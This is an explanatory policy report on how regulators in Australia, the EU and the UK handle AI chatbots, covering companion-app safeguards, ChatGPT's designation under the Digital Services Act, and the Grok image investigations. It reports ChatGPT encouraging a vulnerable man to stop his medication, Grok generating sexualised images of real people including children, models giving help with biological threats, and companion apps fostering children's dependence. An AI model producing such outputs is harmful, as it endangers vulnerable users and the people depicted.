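On 16 October 2025, a few weeks after registering the codes, eSafety sent notices to the makers of Character.AI, Nomi (made by Glimpse.AI), Chai and Chub AI. eSafety asked about July to September 2025, before the children's codes applied to these apps. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which eSafety published in March 2026, summarises the answers.

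Few Australian children use these apps. In a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8%, or about 200,000 children nationwide, had used a companion. 5% had used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, and less than 1% had used each of the other two.

However, assistants and companions are not clearly separate. Of the children who had used either, 54% had done so for purposes eSafety classed as companion-type. That category is broad and includes asking for advice about physical health, but 22% of the children had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or difficulties. The notices did not cover the general-purpose assistants where many of these conversations probably take place.

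None of the four apps had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings, users' own statements about their age, or both. The ratings were a weak barrier because Apple's store, for example, enforced them only when parental controls were on. Three of the apps said they banned or suspended users they found to be under the minimum age, but Chai took no action.

The apps differed much more in what they did once a child had access. The table gives eSafety's figures for staffing, self-harm and new child abuse material.

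| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Directed users to help when prompts mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Share of models with no check on prompts for new abuse material | 0% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of models with no check on outputs for new abuse material | 0% | 11% | 50% | 89% |

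Character.AI had the most complete protections. It ran a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters and fewer characters, and it screened both prompts and replies. But it did not ban users who asked for new child abuse material unless the model produced some. It reported known images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, but not requests for new material.

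eSafety's finding on Chai and self-harm is hard to reconcile with the company's own account. Chai said that when it detected a dangerous message, it switched to another model that offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety nevertheless concluded that Chai did not direct users to help. The replacement model may have offered general comfort without naming a helpline, but the published summary does not settle the point. Chai also relied on an outside company to host one of its models, and that company checked what users typed but not what the model replied.

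Nomi had seven staff in total. It argued that it did not need a separate system for handling distress because a well-trained language model learns to notice it and respond with empathy. That may often be true in ordinary conversation, but it means the same model writes the reply and judges whether it is safe. Users who repeatedly asked Nomi for child abuse material received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inadequate for illegal material.

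Chub AI used only models that members of the public had adapted and shared. It had no tools to detect self-harm or pornography in prompts, and its only filter against requests for new abuse material was a list of banned words. It did not check the models' replies. When it found abuse images in prompts, it deleted the user's account and reported the material to an enforcement authority. Australians who looked for some restricted characters saw a message telling them to use a VPN, software that disguises a user's location.

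These percentages count models rather than conversations, so an unchecked minor model counts as much as an unchecked main one, even though the main one matters far more. Nomi's figures suggest that it ran about six models, so each one accounts for around 17 percentage points. eSafety also gives contradictory figures for Nomi's replies. The share of models with no output check for self-harm is 17% in the text but 83% in the chart description. For pornography, the figures are 33% and 67%.

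User complaints are also a poor measure of safety. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports worldwide about child abuse material in the three months, and Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI is much larger and had people to read the reports, so the gap does not show that Nomi was safer.

eSafety did not test any of the companies' answers. Inman Grant has since asked for more than written assurances. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 she called for regulators to have the skills and powers to examine AI systems independently, which would bring her office closer to the work of Australia's separate AI Safety Institute.

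### What the companies changed

Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed its chat function for those under 18. Chai now requires Australian users to pay for a subscription. Nomi added a hidden instruction for its companions to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm, improved its detection of both, and promised further age checks. Chub AI blocked Australian users.

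eSafety called these moves positive developments and linked them to its notices. The dates suggest that the notices were only part of the cause. eSafety's own findings date Chub AI's withdrawal to 1 October 2025, about two weeks before the notices went out but after the registration of the codes. Chai described its paywall as in place on 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect. The prospect of binding rules probably did at least as much as the questions, though earlier contact with eSafety could also have played a part.

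The changes also protect children unevenly. Character.AI's change is the most direct because it removes the product from the group at risk. Chai's paywall will keep out many children who have no bank card, but it does not establish anyone's age. Chub AI's withdrawal protects only children who do not use a VPN, which Chub AI had recommended to them.

As of early December 2026, eSafety does not appear to have taken any of the four companies to court under the children's codes. To seek a penalty under those codes, it would have to find a breach, direct the company to comply and show that the company had disobeyed. It could, however, go directly to court over a breach of the standard on illegal material.

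### The Digital Duty of Care Act

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act makes services responsible for reducing foreseeable harm before it happens, as Woods and Perrin had proposed in Britain. It covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports a Senate vote of 36 to 23 and a final House of Representatives vote of 97 to 43. Opposition leader Angus Taylor, who calls the law political censorship, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

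The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, obtained a higher maximum penalty. The government had proposed A$109 million, but the Act allows up to 5% of a company's global revenue, which is far more for a company like Google or Meta. For a small companion app, 5% of revenue could be much less than A$109 million, or even the A$49.5 million available under the codes, unless the Act also keeps a fixed amount as an alternative.

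The Act also gives users a right to sue platforms, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Woods and Perrin had left individual claims out of their scheme, and Beeban Kidron complained that the UK's plans for chatbots offered families no redress. Australian families may now be able to sue without waiting for the regulator, but they will still have to persuade a court that the service caused the harm.

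The most important change for companion apps is an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, which the House adopted in October with government support. The amendment adds to the list of harms any chatbot behaviour that imitates emotional closeness and leads a child to depend on the chatbot instead of other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which takes the wording from the Guardian. The later changes that news reports describe concern penalties and the right to sue, so this wording probably survived in the final Act.

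The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* makes clear. It covers the kind of reliance Ofcom raised in its discussion paper, but it will be difficult to apply. The wording requires both simulated intimacy and dependence that replaces human relationships. To detect these, a company would have to track how a child's use develops over weeks, which means monitoring children's private conversations more closely.

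eSafety may also gain better ways to see what children see. Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the committee's report on the bill, lists provisions on access to companies' data and on "sock puppet identities", or invented accounts. Investigators could presumably use such an account to talk to a companion app as a 13-year-old would, instead of relying on the company's description of its safeguards.

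The first of the new powers had taken effect by early December. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the Commissioner can now issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nude images. A general-purpose chatbot that sometimes makes such images would probably not fit that description, so eSafety would have to act against it under the existing codes and standards or the wider duty of care.

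## How the EU Digital Services Act came to cover ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission's stated reason is that ChatGPT can search the web, a feature that can also bring a chatbot under the UK's Online Safety Act. The designation names the whole product, but it is still unclear how much of ChatGPT's ordinary conversation is covered.

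The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) applies the phrase "online safety" to the DSA, although the phrase is not in the law's title. The longest set of duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is headed "due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment". "Safe" has a wide meaning here, since the largest services must also consider elections and fundamental rights.

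### The Act's tiers of duty

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information. Internet access providers only pass information along. Caching services keep temporary copies to speed up delivery. Hosting services store information that users supply and ask them to store. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information available to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do.

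The duties accumulate from one tier to the next. All intermediaries have some basic duties, hosting services must also let people report illegal content, and platforms must also handle complaints and protect children. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term that the EU's AI Act defines differently.

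The Act also limits intermediaries' liability. A hosting service is not liable for an illegal post it does not know about, as long as it acts promptly once it finds out. Lawyers call this protection "safe harbour", and it is based on the idea that the content comes from somebody else.

A chatbot fits this scheme badly because it writes its own replies. A platform can remove a post and tell the author why, and a search engine can rank a harmful website lower. But if a chatbot merges five websites into one paragraph and adds a mistake, there is no author to notify or website to demote. Tobias Mast, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), thinks the DSA suits chatbots in principle, because it aims at a safe online environment across all kinds of service. But he adds that lawmakers designed it for third-party content, so search engines were already a special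 case and chatbots are even more so.

Search engines have no clear place among the Act's categories. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to list them separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text does neither. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to personalise results. The category matters mainly for liability, since the heaviest duties apply to large search engines in any category.

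At first, the Commission did not expect to use the DSA for ChatGPT. When it designated the first group of very large services in April 2023, an official said future AI legislation was more likely to cover such systems, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. The DSA would apply only where a chatbot was combined with a very large service such as Google, Bing or YouTube.

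### The argument over Article 3(j)

Article 3(j), reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language, using a query on any subject. The service must return "results in any format" that contain information related to the request.

When ChatGPT searches the web, it seems to meet this definition. It takes a user's question, looks for relevant websites, and returns a summary with links. The definition does not require a list of results, so a summary can qualify. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite Recital 119 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage which says that AI systems may be used to provide search engines, such as a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into one answer. The recital is good evidence of what EU lawmakers intended because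 they wrote it with chatbots in mind.

One objection is that ChatGPT cannot search every website because publishers can opt out. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that publishers can opt out of Google too, and that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions. The words "in principle" allow for such gaps.

*Searching for Answers* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article by Jacob Schaal and two co-authors, makes a broader case for judging a service by its function. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it put substance above formal classification in deciding who counted as the "provider", and the article calls for the same approach to search. It also cites research finding that chatbots send readers to publishers' websites at a rate 95.7% lower than traditional search.

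The harm to publishers is of little help in interpreting Article 3(j), though it is a good reason to want ChatGPT regulated. A service qualifies for designation if it fits a definition and has enough users, and its risks are assessed afterwards. The paper acknowledges that no court has yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

Replies that ChatGPT composes without searching are much harder to fit into the definition. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that these replies should count too. Training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, and research suggests that models retrieve some facts from those parameters in a fairly orderly way. Replies with and without a search also serve the same purpose for the user.

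This argument reads the text too broadly. Article 3(j) requires a search of websites, and a model answering from its parameters does not search any. If answering questions on every subject were enough, a large encyclopedia would be a search engine. Recital 119 also counts against the argument because it treats a chatbot as a search engine only "to the extent that" it performs searches.

### The case that ChatGPT is partly a platform

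Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. Their best evidence is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users create by adding instructions and documents. Creators can list these publicly for any registered user to find and use. ChatGPT then makes the creator's material available to the public at the creator's request, which meets the Act's definition of a platform. Ofcom reached a similar view of user-made characters under the UK Act.

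They also argue that ordinary chats make ChatGPT a hosting service, because it stores prompts so that users can return to a conversation. Stored chats do not make it a platform, because although users can share a conversation through a link, ChatGPT has no public gallery where strangers can come across it. The authors think only a few changes to the interface would make it one.

Hacker and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, which Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, that large generative models are not hosting services. Users ask for the text but the model produces it, so the provider is no longer neutrally storing other people's information. Lorente and Gardhouse agree that the model's replies fall outside the hosting definition, but they base their case for hosting on prompts and custom GPTs, which users supply.

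Another argument against the platform label concerns liability. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law includes safe harbour, so the label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material, which OpenAI might have welcomed.

The danger is probably smaller than the article suggests. Safe harbour protects a host only for information its users provide, so calling ChatGPT a platform because of its custom GPTs would not automatically protect OpenAI for what the model itself writes. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosting services too, the search label raises the same issue. Still, OpenAI's lawyers could have used a platform label to argue for protection. The search label was also easier for the Commission to apply, because OpenAI had already published a user count for search that could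 be compared with the 45 million threshold, while there was no public count for custom GPTs.

### The designation of 31 August 2026

Since 2024, the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general obligations of a search engine, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September. The Commission then began assessing whether to designate it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that she aimed to finish by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. The Commission finished the assessment at the end of August.

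By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million monthly users, about three and a half times the threshold. The European Commission's official notice, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, classifies ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it is an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The notice also gives the Commission power to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

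Published accounts give three different compliance dates. *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (MLex, 2026) and *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) give the end of November. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the end of December. The Commission's notice allows four months from notification and states the deadline as "by January 2027".

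January is the most reliable start date for ChatGPT's additional duties, so they do not yet apply as of early December 2026. The end of November would allow only three of the four months, and the end of December is correct only if the four months began on the day of the announcement. PPC Land reports that the Commission's notice assigned Reddit to the Irish regulator, but the version now in circulation names the Dutch one, so the Commission may have corrected the notice after publication.

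### The search function or the whole chatbot

MLex reported that a cross-party group of lawmakers asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. The Commission's short notice does not settle this. Its list of designated services, updated on 6 November, still marks the full decision as "not yet available".

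The user figures suggest a narrow scope. They cover users of "ChatGPT search (i.e. our online search features)", as OpenAI put it in a statement quoted by Travel Tomorrow, and leave out people who only chat. The Commission has also designated parts of services before: Snapchat for its social networking features but not its private messaging, and WhatsApp based on the users of Channels, its broadcasting feature.

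The notice names ChatGPT as a single hybrid service. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for a search engine designation as early as 2023, say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They call this consistent with the Snapchat case, but that case seems to show the opposite, since the Commission left out Snapchat's messaging.

Their better argument relies on Article 34 of the Act, which requires a very large service to assess risks from its design and from "related systems". The chat function could be one of these. The same model writes replies with and without search, and ChatGPT switches between them automatically. Suppose a 14-year-old asks for websites about dieting and then spends an hour discussing what to eat. The first reply comes from a search and the later ones may not, but the teenager would see one continuous conversation. If OpenAI retrained the model to make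 it safer, the change would affect both kinds of reply.

The Commission can therefore examine replies that draw on the web, and it has a reasonable argument for examining the rest. It may not use that argument. If it does and OpenAI challenges it, the courts will have to decide what counts as a "related system".

### What OpenAI must do

Designation adds these main duties to those ChatGPT already had:

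- **Risk assessment.** OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include illegal content, harm to children, damage to physical and mental well-being, and threats to fundamental rights, elections and public security.
- **Mitigation.** It must take measures to reduce the risks it finds.
- **Independent audit.** Outside auditors must check its compliance each year, including whether its risk assessments and mitigation measures are adequate.
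- **Researcher access.** Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures work. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.
- **Advertising repository.** OpenAI must keep a public database of the advertisements it shows, with each one's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach. Each entry must stay available for a year after the advertisement last ran.

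The advertising duty came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which began showing advertisements to European users on its Free and Go plans in August 2026. At first, OpenAI selected advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation. The repository will let outsiders see which advertisers wanted to reach people discussing which subjects, but not the conversations themselves.

Researchers' right to public data may be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because nearly everything on ChatGPT's interface is private to one user. Vetted access is more promising but can be slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications under the Act's researcher-access rules by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six.

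The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU company is based there. The Commission's past cases suggest that any fine is a long way off. It designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The same interval would put a first decision on ChatGPT in the second half of 2028, after the model has changed many times.

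Compliance will also be expensive. Schaal and his co-authors cite estimates from $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform. These figures come from studies of older kinds of service, so they are only a rough guide to what OpenAI will pay.

### Auditing a generated answer

Auditors have to judge whether OpenAI's assessments and safeguards are adequate. This is easier than certifying that every reply is safe, but it is still difficult because ChatGPT changes so often. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* that companies have little guidance on assessing the risks of constantly updated AI systems.

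Suppose OpenAI's assessment said that ChatGPT rarely gives teenagers dangerous advice about dieting. To check this, an auditor could write several hundred questions that a teenager might ask, in several EU languages, and put each to ChatGPT many times. The auditor would use both new accounts and accounts with a long history, because ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations. The auditor would record whether each reply was dangerous, whether ChatGPT had searched the web, and whether the websites it cited supported what it wrote.

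The last of these checks helps find the cause of a dangerous claim. If the claim came from a cited website, OpenAI could change how ChatGPT selects its sources. If no source supports it, the model generated it, and better sources may not help. Search companies are familiar with the first problem and AI developers with the second, so an audit team would need people who understand both.

Auditors need to ask the same question many times because ChatGPT's replies can vary. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, an auditor who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need to ask about 3,000 times to raise that chance to 95%. Yet if 1% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asked the question once in a month, about 1,600 people would receive a dangerous reply. The auditor's figures may also no longer hold after OpenAI updates the model.

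Some of the worst harms would not show up in tests of single questions. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine. To find such cases, an auditor would have to simulate conversations that last for days, or read real ones. Reading real ones would be more informative but expose very private material.

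These conversations are also the most likely to happen without a web search. If the designation covers only search, the audit could leave them out and still be legally complete.

The risk of harm to public security brings the audit closer to catastrophic-risk AI safety. Lorente and Gardhouse write that determined users have obtained harmful outputs from models, including help with designing biological threats. An assessment of ChatGPT might have to consider this, although an attacker would probably rely more on information from the model's training than on its web search.

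The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data access for vetted researchers to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, take readers away from news websites. The group did not have to wait for a ruling on chatbots because Google Search was a designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to study ChatGPT in the same way.

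### Other chatbots

ChatGPT was still the only standalone chatbot among the 28 designated services when the Commission updated its list on 6 November 2026, and the list showed no further action on it. A chatbot inside a designated service can come under the Act without its own designation. Grok, for example, is covered through X, where the Commission opened an investigation in January.

Other assistants with web search could follow. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises their providers to prepare now, because four months is a short time to build a compliance programme. The Commission relies on the user numbers that providers report, so how a company counts its users can affect when it crosses the threshold. A provider could count only people whose questions triggered a search. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, since the user does not control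 when it searches.

The Act applies less readily to companion chatbots. An app where users publish characters for others to talk to might be a platform, by the same reasoning that applies to custom GPTs, but the heaviest duties would not apply until it had 45 million monthly EU users. A companion app with no search or sharing features is neither a search engine nor a platform. Even if its stored chats made it a hosting service, the Act would not require it to assess whether it was harming its users.

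The search engine label may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission decided in July 2026 that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. The law also imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control access to important digital markets. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually become one, though it would have to meet a more demanding test than the DSA's.

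## The Grok image investigations of 2026

In late 2025, users of the social network X began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, with its chatbot, Grok. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, created Grok as a general-purpose assistant. X then embedded a version of it in the network, which gave it a much larger audience, as the law firm CMS explains in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Ofcom and the European Commission each opened a formal case against X in January 2026. X changed Grok within days, but neither regulator had reached a decision by early December.

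### The images and X's changes

Nobody has a complete count of the images. Computer Weekly reports that Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Bouchaud found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of these people presented as women. The study covers only a single week, and it doesn't show how many of the images were illegal, since a picture of somebody in swimwear may or may not be illegal.

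The most cited figure for images of children may be too high. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the figure is an estimate, not a minimum. It also includes sexualised images that appeared to show children, which is a looser test than the criminal law's. Even a tenth of that number would be a serious failure.

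Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday to explain how it was protecting UK users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened its investigation the following Monday. Grok's image tool was still open to paying users then. The UK's technology secretary criticised this in a statement reprinted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

By the morning of 15 January, X had announced further changes, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes as measures to stop Grok from altering images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok Assistant on X, and relied partly on blocking by country. That same morning, according to press reports, people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

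Blocking by country fits the Online Safety Act. When it opened the case, Ofcom (2026) noted that the Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. This approach makes sense for most harmful content, which harms the person viewing it, but works less well for fake nudes because the victim is the person depicted. If X hid a fake nude of a British woman only from UK users, her relatives or colleagues abroad could still see it.

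### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not stand-alone Grok

X is a user-to-user service, so the Act's full duties on illegal content apply to it. Non-consensual intimate images and child abuse images are priority illegal content, so X must take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering them. X also had to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service, and adding an image generator was arguably such a change.

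xAI also offers Grok as a separate service. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom was therefore "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It could consider only whether xAI was using proper age checks to keep children away from pornography, and in February it was still deciding whether to open a case on that.

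Suppose a man uses a stand-alone chatbot to make a sexual image of a colleague and keeps it to himself. Creating such an image, or even requesting one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026. The chatbot's supplier had no duty under the Act's illegal-content rules to stop him. If the image is pornographic, the supplier must check that he is an adult, but that doesn't protect his colleague. If he posts the image on X, X's duties apply, but by then the image exists and other people may have copied it.

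By January, Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The fine was for lacking robust age checks, not for generating the images.

Even on X, the company could argue that its own chatbot generated the images, so they were not user-generated content. But Ofcom describes the Grok account in its notices as "being used to create and share" images, which treats users as the ones creating them. Ofcom could also rely on X's duty to manage the risk of people using its service to commit priority offences, since that duty does not obviously depend on who generated an image.

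The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is conducting the UK investigation that deals most directly with Grok's model. It opened a case against X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the ICO is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had suitable safeguards against using people's personal data to make harmful images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody shares the image made from it, so the ICO does not face Ofcom's difficulty with private conversations.

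### The cases against X

The European Commission opened its case two weeks after Ofcom. Both regulators are examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and neither has to prove that X broke the law over any particular image.

| | Ofcom | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 12 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Legal ground | Online Safety Act, sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 |
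| Main steps announced | Binding demands for information; an audit of X and Grok | Formal proceedings; a wider inquiry into X's recommender systems |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Position in early December 2026 | Open, limited mainly to illegal content | Open, no decision |

Ofcom announced its audit on 17 February. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom's researchers planned to examine X and Grok during February and March using the regulator's own accounts and devices. AI evaluators work in a similar way, observing the product rather than relying on the company's description of it.

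In October, Ofcom narrowed the case. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom says it has set aside the children's duties, without making findings on them, so that it can make faster progress on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their users' age, but only under specific conditions, and X fixed the problem immediately. This is the only specific fix that Ofcom's case page credits to its own findings, and it had little to do with the Grok reports that started the investigation. Ofcom plans another update before the end of the year.

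The Commission is considering a wider set of harms. Its press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists gender-based violence and serious damage to physical and mental well-being alongside illegal content. The Act classes these as systemic risks. The Commission is also investigating whether X sent it the required risk assessment before deploying Grok's features.

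X's own risk reports appear to be strong evidence against the company. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as a low risk. Vergnolle also studied how the companies and their software fit together, found that Grok comes in three variants, and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X had to assess. This conclusion would counter an argument from X that Grok is a separate product.

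The Commission's answer will also matter to OpenAI, because the same words in Article 34 may determine how much of ChatGPT's ordinary conversation the Act covers. If X can leave an integrated chatbot out of its risk reports, other companies will have a reason to define their services narrowly too.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner could act more directly against a stand-alone image generator, because its 2024 standard on illegal material applies to AI-generated child abuse material even if nobody shares it. As of early December 2026, eSafety does not appear to have gone to court over Grok. Its new notices against "nudify" services would probably not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

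### Speed

X made its main changes ten days after Ofcom first contacted it and before the Commission had opened its case. Pressure from regulators and public anger probably both contributed, but we cannot tell from the timing how much each mattered. Formal enforcement has been much slower. Nearly eleven months after opening its case, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional decision.

The Commission could have moved faster. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) reports that the Commission may impose interim measures if X does not make "meaningful adjustments". *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) reports that a Commission official was not convinced by X's changes. Even so, the Commission does not appear to have imposed interim measures.

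Ofcom has no similar power. It can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it, but the court must find the order proportionate. In a letter to the Lords committee on 6 October, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a final one (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to act during an investigation in urgent cases, with safeguards. With such a power, Ofcom might have been able to order X in the first week of January to switch off the image feature. Blocking all of X would have been far more drastic and would also have affected millions of people who had never used Grok.

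Vergnolle calls the EU case a make-or-break test, arguing that if the Commission cannot enforce the law where child abuse images are involved, it has little chance with disinformation or addictive design. Her argument has some force, but the illegality of the images does not settle whether X broke the law. The Commission has to show that X's assessment and precautions were inadequate, and to defend its view of which parts of Grok belong to X's service. A slow decision that survives a court challenge would help later cases more than a quick one that is overturned. But the gaps in X's published reports should be easy to establish, so a long delay on that part of the case would be harder to excuse.

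### A model failure handled by content regulators

The evidence suggests that Grok's weak safeguards were the main cause. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents suggesting that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit also allege that xAI did not implement "industry-standard guardrails", although a complaint gives only one side. X was able to restrict the feature within days, which suggests that at least some better safeguards had been available earlier.

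In AI safety terms, this is misuse, as is a would-be attacker's request for help with a pathogen. Developers use some of the same defences against both, and the two differ mainly in how many people a single success can hurt.

AI safety institutes barely appear in the official account of the case. Ofcom's notices list the ICO and unspecified "others" as partners, and the Commission worked with Ireland's media regulator. None of these notices mentions the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) or a counterpart abroad. An institute could have helped without being mentioned, for example by testing whether X's changes worked.

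Content regulators took the lead mostly because they had the legal powers. Ofcom could demand documents from X and threaten a fine, whereas the UK institute tests models and advises government. The images were also public and sharing them was already a crime, so Ofcom did not need to predict future harm. And since the Bletchley summit, governments had focused the institutes on much rarer and more severe dangers.

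The drawback of this division was that Ofcom's rules apply most clearly once an image can reach other people, but the best time to prevent the harm was before Grok produced it. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, made a similar point on 2 December 2026, when the EU's outright ban on certain AI systems began to apply. "Removing content after the harm is done", she said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, is "not nearly enough".

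The AI Act's ban covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it applies both to systems designed for this purpose and to systems where such images are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because they lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore be illegal in the EU because of weak safeguards, even if nobody shares the images it makes. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

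Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new provisions when it had not yet enforced the old ones. That is a reasonable complaint in the case of Grok on X. But the heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large services and their related systems, so they would not cover a small stand-alone image generator. The ban does cover such generators, although courts and regulators still have to decide which safeguards count as effective. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

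### Changes to the law

In the UK, the case led the government to promise rules for all chatbots and Parliament to pass section 216A, which lets ministers write them. In the EU, the Commission's original package of AI Act amendments, proposed in November 2025, did not contain the ban, and the Council and Parliament added it in 2026, after the scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In Australia, the digital duty of care law passed in November 2026, but plans for it predated the scandal by a year.

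## What the AI safety institutes test, and why several dropped "safety" from their names

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the official notices on Grok do not mention, has more than 100 technical specialists who study what the most capable AI models could do if misused or left without human supervision. The government opened the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute four months later, and the international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. Neither the British nor the American institute can fine a company, and both rely on developers to share their models before release.

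### What the UK institute tests

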